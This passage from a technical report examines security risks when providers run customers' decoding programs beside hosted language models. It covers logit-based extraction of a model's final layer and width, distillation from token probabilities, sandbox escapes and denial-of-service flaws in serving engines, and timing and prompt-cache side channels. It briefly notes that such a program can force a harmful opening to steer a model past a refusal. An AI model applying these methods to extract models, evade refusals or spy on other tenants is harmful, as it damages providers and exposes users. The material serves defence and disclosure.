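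The final layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters, about 2% (131 million) in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and about 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because it depends on the final layer being a plain multiplication and the earlier layers contain other kinds of steps.

According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had the basic idea in 2020 but didn't realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected providers in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The team deleted the data from the attack and published the paper that month.

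### An independent estimate and a use for customers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) reached the same conclusion independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000. The variation dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. They still estimated the width at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only add directions. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a similar number of parameters for each token. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed either figure.

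Finlayson and colleagues think customers can benefit from the same property, because the set of logit lists a model can produce identifies the model like a fingerprint. They tested this on Pythia-70m, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. An output fitted the snapshot that produced it but not the ones just before and after.

A customer could therefore check whether a provider has secretly changed its model. If the logits change but the fingerprint stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes too, the final layer is different, which usually points to a full round of fine-tuning. An auditor could also catch a company selling an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

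### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI kept both features, but logit bias now affects only which token the sampler picks and not the logprobs that the API returns. The blog post describes Google's change similarly, as a limit on using logprobs and logit bias together. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias. By default, vLLM already returns logprobs that logit bias doesn't affect.

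Withholding logprobs makes extraction more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits from the chosen tokens alone, as long as they could set biases, at roughly ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 without them.

Some honest customers lost a feature they relied on. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user explained that they had set high biases so that the returned logprobs would cover only the tokens they cared about. This sensible method, which could be used to score multiple-choice answers, for instance, stopped working. Users in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that the API could now return 20 logprobs per token instead of 5, so customers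 could see more of the likely tokens but could no longer get the logprob of a particular unlikely one.

Carlini and colleagues considered several other defences:

- Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens would stop the attack, but customers could no longer make a word slightly more or less likely.
- Adding noise to the logits would also work if there were enough of it, at some cost to the quality of the results.
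- Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would mean keeping records of everyone's prompts and pooling them across accounts, which creates a privacy risk.
- Adding a further layer with a non-linear step would remove the low-rank pattern, but the layer would be very large.
- Adding false directions to the final layer would make the model look wider than it is. In a demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024.

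OpenAI's remedy does little to protect a service that runs decoding programs, because a program that can read the whole list of probabilities doesn't need logit bias. Noise and false directions would still work, since the provider adds them before any program sees the logits. False directions seem the better choice for hiding the width because they barely affect the model's predictions, but they don't make distillation any harder.

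### Extraction through a narrower API

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what a customer could still learn from a single logprob per token, with no logit bias. They say most commercial providers now limit access this way, although OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models.

They tested 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average, but were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. They also timed the models' responses, because long prompts take longer to process in models with more layers or greater width. Given the correct width, their estimates of the number of layers and the total number of parameters were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

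The timing method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier attack, with a median of about 400 billion per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's width would cost about $400,000. The researchers ran the models themselves, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a busy commercial service. The restrictions since 2024 therefore seem to have worked reasonably well, although they haven't stopped the leak completely.

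A decoding program could measure timing more easily, because its measurements wouldn't include the delays of the public internet. Microsoft Research's prototype avoids this by not letting programs read a clock.

A model's text alone reveals some information about its size. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method that estimates a model's size from how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Restricting access to token probabilities would not prevent this.

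### How much more a decoding program can read

The table compares how many probabilities a customer can see in an answer of 1,000 tokens.

| Type of access | Per token | Per 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 0 |
| One logprob per token | 1 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI's API before March 2024 | 5 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI's API after the change | 20 | 20,000 |
| Pie's default limit | 256 | 256,000 |
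| Llama 3's full vocabulary | 128,000 | 128 million |

The last row applies to programs in Symphony and to logits processors that customers supply in SGLang. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a customer of an older API that returned five logprobs needed about 25,000 calls to reconstruct one full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A program with full access gets that list from a single pass through the model.

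The default that Gim and colleagues chose for Pie, 256 logits per step, reveals much less, as long as customers can't raise it. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have hidden states with 4,096 entries, and 256 logits aren't enough to determine one. But the lists from different steps overlap, and Ellis and colleagues got useful estimates by combining logprobs they had collected one at a time. Collecting 256 at each step would presumably take far fewer tokens, though nobody seems to have published a measurement.

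### What a recovered final layer is worth

Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the final layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits of their methods outweigh the harm to providers, because knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better model. Both teams had some interest in presenting their work as safe to publish, but the argument is sound. A copy of the final layer can't generate text without the layers before it, and a company that trains its own model gets a final layer anyway.

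The width is somewhat more useful to competitors because it suggests how large a model is, and therefore roughly what it costs to run. Carlini and colleagues say a recovered layer might also improve other attacks, but they didn't test this. None of this matters for a host that serves only open-weight models.

The more serious worry in 2024 was that someone would extend the method to deeper layers. None of the later work described here does so. Ellis and colleagues estimate overall dimensions but recover no parameters.

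### Copying behaviour instead of parameters

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher, without needing the teacher's parameters. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) distinguishes hard distillation, which uses only the teacher's text, from soft distillation, which uses its token probabilities. Many closed APIs don't expose those probabilities.

With text alone, the student learns from one token at each position, and training minimises $-\log P_S(y)$, where $y$ is the token the teacher produced and $P_S$ is the student's probability for it. With the teacher's probabilities $P_T$, training minimises

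$$-\sum_v P_T(v) \log P_S(v)$$

over all tokens $v$. In the breakfast example, a single text might show only that the teacher wrote "toast". The probabilities also show that "eggs" was a plausible choice at 0.24 and "soup" a weak one at 0.09. To estimate the figure for "eggs" to within about three percentage points from text alone, a customer would need roughly 200 draws at the same position. The saving in real training is smaller than that suggests, because a student learns from many similar passages and the chance differences partly average out.

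Developers train some of their own models on the token probabilities of larger ones. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained smaller models in that family this way.

A student model may not need many of its teacher's probabilities per token. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026), of NVIDIA, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter one. They used only the teacher's 15 most likely tokens at each position, plus the markers that open and close its reasoning. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the student did as well as one trained on all 151,936 tokens. The top 15 held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions, so the student had little to learn from the rest.

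The number of tokens needed depends on the model. Students in NVIDIA's Nemotron family needed 131, and with 26 or fewer they failed to mark the end of their reasoning. Pie's default of 256 would be enough for both Nemotron and Qwen3, and OpenAI's 20 would probably have been enough for Qwen3.

There is some evidence that leaving out the less likely tokens harms the student. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved that keeping only the top probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and found that the student performed worse as a result. That result concerns pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict text, whereas Ghita and Desai started with a capable student. A limit on visible probabilities would therefore hinder somebody building a model from scratch more than somebody improving an existing one.

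Neither experiment shows how much more the probabilities reveal than the text alone. Nie, Zhu and colleagues compared the two directly in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026). They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on school maths problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies of the original model on different kinds of output from the improved one and measured how much of the gain each copy recovered. They did the same for a programming skill.

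| What the student learned from | Maths gain recovered | Programming gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the most likely tokens | 12% | 46% |
| Scores of all tokens | 56% | 44% |
| Written solutions | 96% | 100% |
| Written solutions and scores | 103% | not reported |

(The maths result in the first row and both maths results in the next two rows come from training on the same kind of problem. The programming results have wider margins of error.)

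The written solutions were by far the most useful, and 2,000 of them were enough for the maths result. The students in the first two rows were trained on the teacher's scores for the problems but never on a worked solution, so they could not learn how the teacher reasoned from one step to the next. The last row matches what a customer could get from a decoding program, which can read both the solution and the scores at every step. In that row, the scores added only about seven percentage points over the text alone, which is close to the variation between runs.

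The experiment used one very small model, and the student started as an exact copy of the teacher's original version. A competitor trying to copy a leading model would have a different starting point and much more to learn, and richer probabilities might help more in that case. But the result suggests that a provider that sells text can't prevent distillation by hiding the probabilities.

A theoretical result supports more caution about full access. Nie and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty that a customer who can query full lists of probabilities can efficiently learn a model's behaviour if the model has a low-rank structure across whole sequences. "Efficiently" here means that the work grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, which could still be far too much in practice. An uncapped decoding program would give customers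 the access that the proof assumes, which commercial APIs don't.

A successful copy also matters for safety because it runs on someone else's machines, where the original provider's filters, logs and account bans no longer apply. Its new owner can decide whether it refuses anything.

### Limiting what a program can learn

A provider can limit the information a program receives and still let it choose the token. For example, the provider can return the top tokens' scores relative to each other instead of their actual probabilities. Suppose the breakfast program receives only a logit of 2 for "toast" and a logit of 1 for "eggs". "Soup" scores no higher than "eggs", so its probability could be anything from 0 to 0.21. If the program receives logprobs instead, it can subtract the two known probabilities from one and get exactly 0.09.

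With $K$ visible tokens out of $V$, the largest possible share for the hidden ones is

$$U = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest visible logit and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of the visible ones. For the maths model with 20 visible tokens, Nie and colleagues found an average of 0.91, compared with an actual hidden share of 0.18. Relative scores therefore leave much more uncertainty about the full list. A program that samples only from the visible tokens can work just as well with them, but one that needs to know how confident the model is can't. The protection is also weaker if the customer already has the open model from which the provider made its own.

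A program can do its calculations on the provider's server and send out only the result, so limits on outgoing data would help only when the result is large. No realistic limit would stop a program from sending out the model's width, which is a single number. A limit would help protect the final layer, which for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model would take up about 260 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

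Training data for distillation is much larger. Ghita and Desai used about 906 million token positions. At six bytes per entry, storing the top 15 probabilities at every position would take about 80 gigabytes, and storing the top 256 would take about 1.4 terabytes. The text alone would take less than 4 gigabytes. Few ordinary applications have a reason to send out that much probability data, so a provider that measured each program's outgoing data would have a fair chance of noticing soft distillation. Hard distillation, which needs only the text, would look much like any other large text generation job.

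## Running customer code safely on the provider's machines

Logs, probes and caps on visible probabilities work only while the customer's program stays within the functions the provider has given it. A program that broke out could read the model's parameters directly, along with other customers' prompts, and turn off the logging. Customers can also cause trouble without a full program, since in some recorded cases a text pattern was enough to halt a server.

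### Formats that exhaust the server

A format for constrained decoding can be unsafe even though it contains no code, because the engine must first compile it into a state machine, which takes time and storage. vLLM has several times failed to limit the time or the storage.

A March 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-29770*, describes how requests to vLLM could fill a server's disk. Outlines, one of the libraries vLLM uses for constrained decoding, saved every compiled format to disk for reuse, so a stream of short requests with different formats could use up the space. Operators who had chosen another library as their default were also at risk, because a request could select Outlines by name.

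A month later, the same problem occurred in memory, where XGrammar, vLLM's default library, stored compiled formats without a limit. *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025), in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, lists no workaround for older versions except restricting API access to trusted users, so a public service that couldn't upgrade would have had to close.

The flaws recorded in 2026 involve requests that take too long to process. A customer can describe a format with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, and some short expressions need an enormous state machine. If each added piece doubles the number of states, 30 pieces need about a billion. vLLM compiled these expressions without a time limit, so a single request could hang a worker (one of the processes that do the engine's work) indefinitely, as OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reports. The code for the Outlines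 library rejected certain constructions but did not estimate how complex the state machine would be. vLLM's developers fixed this for XGrammar and Outlines, but in August OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) recorded the same flaw in a third library that the fix had missed.

| Flaw | What a customer could exhaust | Severity | First fixed version of vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29770 | Disk space | no NVD score | 0.8.0 |
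| GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9 | Memory | 6.5 | 0.8.4 |
| CVE-2026-55574 | A worker's time | 8.7 | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-73556 | A processor core's time | 5.3 | 0.26.0 |

Severity scores run from 0 to 10. The 8.7 and the 5.3 come from different versions of the scoring system and are also based on different judgements of the impact on the server's availability, which was rated high for the 8.7 and low for the 5.3. None of the four flaws lets a customer read other people's data or run code.

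Some of these problems can arise without malice. For example, an application that generates a slightly different template for each user would gradually fill an unlimited cache.

The provider also needs a limit per customer, in addition to a time limit on each request. If the engine stopped processing an expression after two seconds, a customer who sent a bad one every two seconds would still keep a worker busy full-time. The August flaw is a good argument for putting these limits outside the libraries. Whichever library it uses, a provider could compile every format in a separate process with a fixed allowance of time and memory, and end the process when it exceeds either.

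### SGLang's logits processors

The stakes are much higher when a customer can send a logits processor. SGLang accepts one as packed Python code if the operator has turned the option on. In May 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-7304, that lets anyone who can reach the service run code of their own on the host, without a password or key. Both Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the report by the group that found the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) rate it 9.8. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution.)

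The cause is how the server unpacks the code. Python's usual format for storing objects, pickle, can contain instructions that Python runs during unpacking, and SGLang uses an extension of that format. The server therefore runs any such instructions in the package before checking that it contains a logits processor. Python's documentation warns about this risk.

The option is off by default, but Antiproof notes that SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, so some operators may have turned it on without meaning to accept customers' code. Published accounts differ on whether SGLang's multimodal generation mode must also be on. CERT/CC says it must, while Antiproof lists only the option itself and a reachable generation endpoint as preconditions. It is safer for operators to assume that Antiproof is right.

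Antiproof told SGLang's maintainers about the flaw on March 10, and CERT/CC notified them on April 2. Neither had received a reply or seen a patch when they published. In mid-June, GitLab still listed no fix and listed versions up to 0.5.12 as affected. The advice in the meantime was to keep the service off untrusted networks.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), a July notice about a similar flaw elsewhere in the engine, reports that the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a format that holds only data. SGLang still used pickle by default at that point.

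A data-only format is a good remedy for messages between parts of the engine, but it can't make a customer's logits processor safe, because the processor is code that the server has to run. Even if SGLang checked every sender's key and confirmed that each package contained a genuine processor, a customer's processor could still open files, contact other machines and read the memory of the process it runs in. SGLang loads it as a trusted Python object with all the server's permissions and no sandbox. Every customer allowed to use the feature therefore has the same access that the unpacking flaw gives strangers.

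Banning dangerous Python functions one by one is a poor substitute for a sandbox. SGLang tried something like this in another part of the engine, with an unpacker that blocks items on a list. In a further notice dated July 30, CERT/CC reported that attackers could get past the unpacker because the list was incomplete. The notice also describes a flaw that let outsiders copy all of a model's parameters if the operator had set no API keys. Somebody who controls the server can copy the whole model, whereas the extraction attacks of 2024 took careful mathematics and thousands of queries to recover a model's final layer.

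### How Wasm confines a program

Pie and Microsoft Research's prototype both run customers' code as Wasm, using the open-source program Wasmtime. A Wasm program can calculate, read and write its own memory, and call functions, but Wasm has no instruction for opening a file or contacting another computer. Wasmtime translates the program into instructions for the host's processor and builds these limits into the translated code.

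The program's memory is a single block, and every address it can specify is measured from the start of that block. If the block is 16 megabytes and the program tries to read data 20 megabytes from the start, Wasmtime stops it. Another customer's prompt may be elsewhere in the same machine's memory, but the program has no way to refer to it.

A Wasm program can affect things outside its block of memory only by calling functions that the host supplies. Its file must list the functions it needs, so a provider can check the list and reject the file before any of it runs. Microsoft Research's prototype grants very little access. Most of the standard operating-system functions are present but do nothing, apart from one that prints debugging messages. Pie grants much more access, including to the web.

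Running time needs a separate limit, because a program can loop forever without calling anything. Wasmtime can enforce one in two ways. It can give the program a budget of instructions, called fuel, and stop it when the fuel runs out. Or it can have the program check a shared counter each time it goes round a loop, and stop it once the counter passes a deadline. Fuel stops a program at the same point every time, but counting instructions slows the program down more.

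Microsoft Research adds a further barrier by running each module in its own process. This lets the operating system limit the module's processor time and helps protect against timing attacks. The software that manages the modules can also run under a different user account from the serving engine, so a program that escaped wouldn't automatically have the engine's permissions.

These protections slow the code somewhat. Microsoft Research found that highly optimised code took less than twice as long in Wasmtime as directly on the processor. The difference hardly matters for a program that needs two milliseconds of a 50-millisecond step.

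### Escapes from Wasmtime

These protections hold only if Wasmtime translates programs correctly. The Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, announced 12 flaws at once in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), three times as many as in all of 2025. The developers had spent three weeks searching the code with new AI tools, which found 11 of the 12. Two of the flaws allowed a program to escape the sandbox, and both had a severity score of 9.0.

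One of these escapes affected Arm processors. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a notice from the Julia programming language's security database, explains that Wasmtime could calculate the address for a single memory access twice, once to check it and once to use it, and get different results. A program could therefore pass the check with a permitted address and then read or write elsewhere in the host's memory.

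Wasmtime's developers had formally verified this part of the translator by checking its rules mathematically. But a later version introduced the bug, and they hadn't updated the mathematical model to match. When they did, the verification flagged the same bug that the AI tools had found. Wasmtime also lacks continuous fuzzing (automated testing with huge numbers of odd inputs) on Arm processors, because the outside service it relies on doesn't support them.

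The other escape was in Winch, a newer translator. Neither escape affected Cranelift, the older translator, on x86-64 processors, the combination production systems have used most. That is reassuring for many providers, but some of Nvidia's recent AI servers pair their GPUs with Arm processors, and running customers' programs on those relies on code that has been tested less.

The April batch also included a low-severity leak between programs when Wasmtime uses pooling, which means it sets memory aside in advance and reuses it. Pie relies on pooling to launch programs quickly, with room for up to 1,000 at a time.

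The AI search found less after the first week and nothing new after the second, so the tools had probably found most of what they could in the code they covered, which was mainly translation and the core of the runtime. A later advisory, RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*, concerns file access and has a severity score of 8.8. Few decoding programs need files, so a provider can withhold all file access, which should prevent programs from exploiting this kind of flaw.

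### Filters, second kernels and virtual machines

Wasm requires customers to compile their programs to a special format. Other methods accept ordinary programs and control how they interact with the kernel, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and devices.

The lightest method is a system-call filter. Programs request services from the kernel through system calls, and the filter allows only those on a list. Linux has more than 300 system calls, but its strictest setting allows only four: read, write, exit and one for returning from an interruption. Those could be enough for a simple decoding program that receives probabilities through one open channel and returns its choices through another. But the permitted calls still go to the kernel that all tenants share, so a flaw in how it handles any of them could undo the protection.

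Containers, such as those made with Docker, also share the host's kernel, though they give each program its own view of the files and the network. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes flaws in runc, a widely used tool for starting containers. These flaws could let someone who supplies a malicious configuration access sensitive parts of the host. One of them, rated 7.3 for severity, also bypassed the Linux security modules that many operators add as a second barrier.

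Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the customer's program and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and carries out most of the customer's system calls itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker usually has to defeat both kernels. System calls take longer this way but plain calculation doesn't, which suits a decoding program that calculates for a while and then makes a call or two per token. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* describes one of gVisor's own flaws, rated 6.8 for severity, in which a process briefly ran with almost full administrator rights, letting users without special permissions reach restricted files.

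Firecracker, which AWS released as open source, gives each customer a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's hardware enforces the separation. A companion program called the jailer adds ordinary Linux restrictions around each virtual machine in case code escapes it. The jailer needed a fix in January 2026 because, in some circumstances, a user could overwrite files on the host (AWS, *CVE-2026-1386*, 2026).

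AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, in Firecracker itself. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. Either attack required the operator to have turned on an optional feature, and running code on the host also required other conditions, such as a custom kernel. AWS fixed both flaws and says that neither affected its own services.

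The conditions required for an escape are a better basis for ranking these methods than the number of advisories, because a project that searches harder for flaws will find more. The Firecracker flaw needed an unusual configuration, whereas the Arm flaw in Wasmtime was in the basic operations of reading and writing memory.

### Fitting a sandbox into a few milliseconds

Gim and colleagues chose Wasm for Pie as the best balance of isolation, start-up time and portability. In their view, ordinary processes isolate programs less well, and containers start too slowly and use too many resources when programs start and stop constantly. They also say that embedded interpreters for small languages such as Lua offer weaker isolation and often make calls to the host slower. Their comparison doesn't cover gVisor or Firecracker.

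A sandbox can cause delay when it starts, which happens once per program, and when it exchanges data with the engine, which happens at every token. The exchanges add little delay. In Pie, the step from a customer's program to the control layer adds about 0.001 milliseconds per token, and the step from the control layer to the separate process that runs the model adds about 0.006. Exchanges with a virtual machine would presumably take longer, but they would have to be about a hundred times slower than that second step to add 1% to the 65.59 milliseconds that Pie takes per token with its largest test model.

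Start-up time is a better argument for Wasm. Firecracker's specification allows 125 milliseconds for a virtual machine to begin running its first program, about as long as Pie takes to produce two tokens. This delay would almost triple the running time of a program that labels a review with a single token, though nobody would notice it in a 1,000-token answer, which takes over a minute. Pie's launch times of 10 to 81 milliseconds include a trip across the network, so Wasm's advantage is larger than these figures suggest.

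Virtual machines also use more memory, since each has its own kernel. At 64 megabytes per virtual machine, the 896 programs in Pie's launch test would need about 57 gigabytes before they did any work.

| Method | What separates the program from the host | Start-up | Fit with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | A list of permitted calls to a shared kernel | As fast as an ordinary process | Good as an extra barrier |
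| Container | Separate views of a shared kernel | Slower than a process | Poor for short programs |
| gVisor | A second kernel | Similar to a container | Reasonable for longer programs |
| Firecracker | Hardware and a separate kernel | Up to 125 ms | Good for long runs or whole customers |
| Wasm | Checks built into the translated program | Fastest when Wasmtime has already compiled the program | Good for many short programs |

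A provider can combine virtual machines with Wasm by keeping one virtual machine running for each active customer and starting all of that customer's programs inside it as Wasm modules. The programs would launch quickly, and one that escaped from Wasm would still be in a machine that held only its own customer's data. Pie's pooled memory suggests that its programs share a single Wasmtime process. If they do, one escape could expose every tenant's messages and tokens.

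SGLang's logits processors would be harder to confine because they work on the scores for a whole batch of texts while the scores are still on the GPU. To run a processor in a sandbox on the CPU, the engine would have to copy the scores over at every step. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per score, the scores for 64 texts take up about 16 megabytes, which would take roughly 0.7 milliseconds to copy at 25 gigabytes per second. The processor would then have to work through millions of scores on the CPU, which is slower. The added time seems acceptable in a step of 20 to 50 milliseconds, but customers would lose the Python libraries that make processors easy to write. The engine could also give each processor only the scores for its own customer's texts.

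### Quotas

A program can use up resources that other programs on the same machine need, even if it never escapes its sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes how programs running in Wasmtime could crash the host or make it allocate arbitrarily large amounts of memory. The host allocated this memory while handling the programs' calls, so limiting each program's own memory would not have prevented the problem.

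Wasmtime's developers added the missing limits in February 2026. But according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026), the patched older versions leave the limits off by default to avoid breaking existing software, so an operator who installs one of these versions still has the problem unless they turn the limits on.

On a server like Pie, the scarcest resource is often the part of GPU memory that holds the KV cache. The cache for one token takes up

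$$m = 2 \times n_{\text{layers}} \times n_{\text{heads}} \times d_{\text{head}} \times b$$

bytes, where the 2 covers the two lists of numbers (keys and values) that each layer stores, $n_{\text{heads}}$ is the number of sets of each, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of each list, and $b$ is the number of bytes per entry. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 131,072 bytes. The GPU in Pie's tests has 24 gigabytes of memory and the model's parameters take up 16, so there is room for about 60,000 tokens at most. A single program that reserved that many would leave nothing for the others, and under Pie's current rule it would be the newer programs that shut down.

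If 128 programs shared the space equally, each would get fewer than 500 tokens, too few to read a long document. A more practical quota would guarantee each customer a modest share and lend out any free space, which the system could take back. Gim and colleagues suggest something similar, with quotas, priorities and the option of moving cache pages from the GPU to ordinary memory. Quotas should apply to customers as well as programs, since a customer who has reached the limit for one program can start another.

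A quota on GPU time and memory would be fairer than one on calls, because GPU time and memory are what one customer's program takes away from others. Beam search makes more than ten times as many calls per output token to the part of Pie that runs the model as plain text completion does. A call limit just high enough for 1,000 tokens of plain text would therefore stop a beam search after fewer than 100 tokens, even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

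### Limits on network access

When a Pie program fetches a web page, the request comes from the provider's own network. Other machines on that network may accept such a request even though they would reject it from the public internet. SGLang has already had a flaw of this kind. The CERT/CC notice of July 30 describes an endpoint that fetched images from user-supplied addresses without checking them, so an outsider could reach internal services and secrets.

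Under the capability-based access that Gim and colleagues suggest, a program needs the provider's permission for each destination it contacts, even if it knows the address. For example, the provider might let a travel company's program contact only one airline's booking service. Pie's control layer would be the natural place to enforce this.

The provider would have to check where a request ends up as well as the domain name in it. A permitted website can redirect the request to another address, and the owner of a domain name can point it at a machine inside the provider's network. Sending all such requests through a separate machine that has no route to internal services would be safer.

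A program that is only allowed to fetch web pages can still send data out, because a web address can contain text. Each request can pass a few hundred characters to the site's owner. The provider can limit who receives that text by listing permitted sites, and how much they receive by capping the number of requests. The strictest option is to give programs no network access, as Microsoft Research does. Customers would then have to go back to making tool calls from their own computers, and agents would lose much of Pie's speed advantage.

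### Reviewing code before it runs

A provider could also review a program before running it. vLLM lets only the operator load logits processors, which makes this review possible and is why it's reasonable to run them without a sandbox. But if the reviewer misses something, the processor has unrestricted access to the server. A sandbox would usually reduce the harm from such a mistake.

Reading the code is feasible for small programs, such as Pie's samples, which are 38 to 255 lines long. A provider could approve a program once, record a digital fingerprint of the compiled file, and then run only files with approved fingerprints. Customers would have to wait for approval after every change, which would be tedious for anyone still experimenting but acceptable for a finished product.

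Programs that run other programs are harder to review. One of Pie's samples is a 62-line agent that compiles to 6.7 megabytes because it includes a complete JavaScript interpreter for code that the model writes as it goes. A reviewer could approve all 62 lines without learning what the JavaScript will do. Similarly, the ready-made Python and JavaScript controllers in Microsoft Research's prototype accept a new script with each request, so reviewing a controller would not show what the scripts do. The sandbox still confines the scripts, since the interpreter runs inside it.

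Automatic review also has a theoretical limit, because Pie's programs can express any computation and no algorithm can determine what every such program will do. A grammar for constrained decoding is much easier to analyse, though vLLM's trouble with regular expressions shows that even a narrow format can take a lot of computing resources to process.

Customers who run programs written by other people also need some protection. A malicious program could do harm without escaping the sandbox, because the customer would give it the prompts and documents it was designed to steal. The list of websites the program is permitted to contact may be more useful here than the sandbox, and customers would want to see that list before running the program.

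### What a sandbox doesn't control

The provider's other protections depend on the sandbox. A program that escaped could stop the probes from running, delete its own log or copy the secret key for a text watermark. The provider should therefore keep the probes, log and key outside the customer's process, preferably on a separate machine.

Even a perfect sandbox would not control what text the model produces. A sandbox limits which functions a program can call and how much of the machine it can use, but a program can steer a model past a refusal with ordinary functions. The Pie program that continued "Hello, " passed the most likely token back to the model each time. A program that forces a harmful opening makes the same calls in the same order but passes back different tokens, and the sandbox handles a token's number like any other number.

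For the same reason, none of the fixes described here would make such misuse harder. An update to Wasmtime can close an escape route, but the program in this example never leaves its block of memory. It doesn't need files or the network, and it can return the answer through the same message function that legitimate programs use. A reasonable quota wouldn't stop it either, because it would make far fewer calls than a beam search.

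## Information leaking between customers on shared servers

A program can learn about other customers without leaving its sandbox, because their activity affects how quickly its own calls return. Customers share the accelerator (usually a GPU), its memory, batches, the scheduler that decides whose requests wait and, on some engines, cached text.

### What a customer can time

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, split the wait for the first token into parts:

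$$T = g + r + \sum_{k \in W} d_k + \sum_{k \in E} d_k$$

$g$ is the time spent on the network and at the provider's gateway, and $r$ is the time left in the running batch. $W$ stands for the batches that run while the request waits, $E$ for the batches that process it, and $d_k$ for the duration of each batch. Other customers' work changes $r$ and the first sum. The second sum shrinks if the engine has already cached the start of the prompt.

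Caching can save a lot of time. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured 149.6 milliseconds for a new text of 2,119 tokens and 32.8 milliseconds when the same text was cached, using a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. A fast answer can therefore reveal that somebody recently sent the same text. This matters most for standard forms. If only an account number varies, a single request can be enough to check whether a particular account appeared in a recent request.

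For a client across the internet, $g$ is often tens of milliseconds and varies from one request to the next. A program running in Pie avoids almost all of this delay, since a call to the model's side adds only 10 to 300 microseconds to the GPU's work. The program can also time each stage of the calculation separately. By Addagada's figures, a cached block of 16 tokens saves about 0.9 milliseconds. Internet delays could easily hide a difference that small, but Pie's delays are too short to hide it.

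The GPU also adds some timing noise. In the *Isonomy* tests, the duration of a batch typically differed from its predicted value by 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds, even though Sun and Xiao knew how much work the batch contained. A program running on the server can detect small differences more easily, but one measurement of a short text would still be weak evidence.

In Pie, a program reuses another program's cache only if it requests the pages by name, which prevents accidental cache sharing. Programs still share batches, so how long a program waits depends on how much work the others have submitted.

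### The 2025 caching audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750. For comparison, the team also timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 response times of each kind and applied a one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

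$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

$F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within time $t$. If 60% of the repeated prompts but only 20% of the new ones got a response within 300 milliseconds, then $D$ is at least 0.4. With 250 responses of each kind, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of $D$ or more is roughly $e^{-250D^2}$, or about 4 in a billion billion for a gap of 0.4. The team required a probability below one in 100 million, which meant a gap of at least about 0.27, and set an even lower limit on the probability when it ran several tests on one service.

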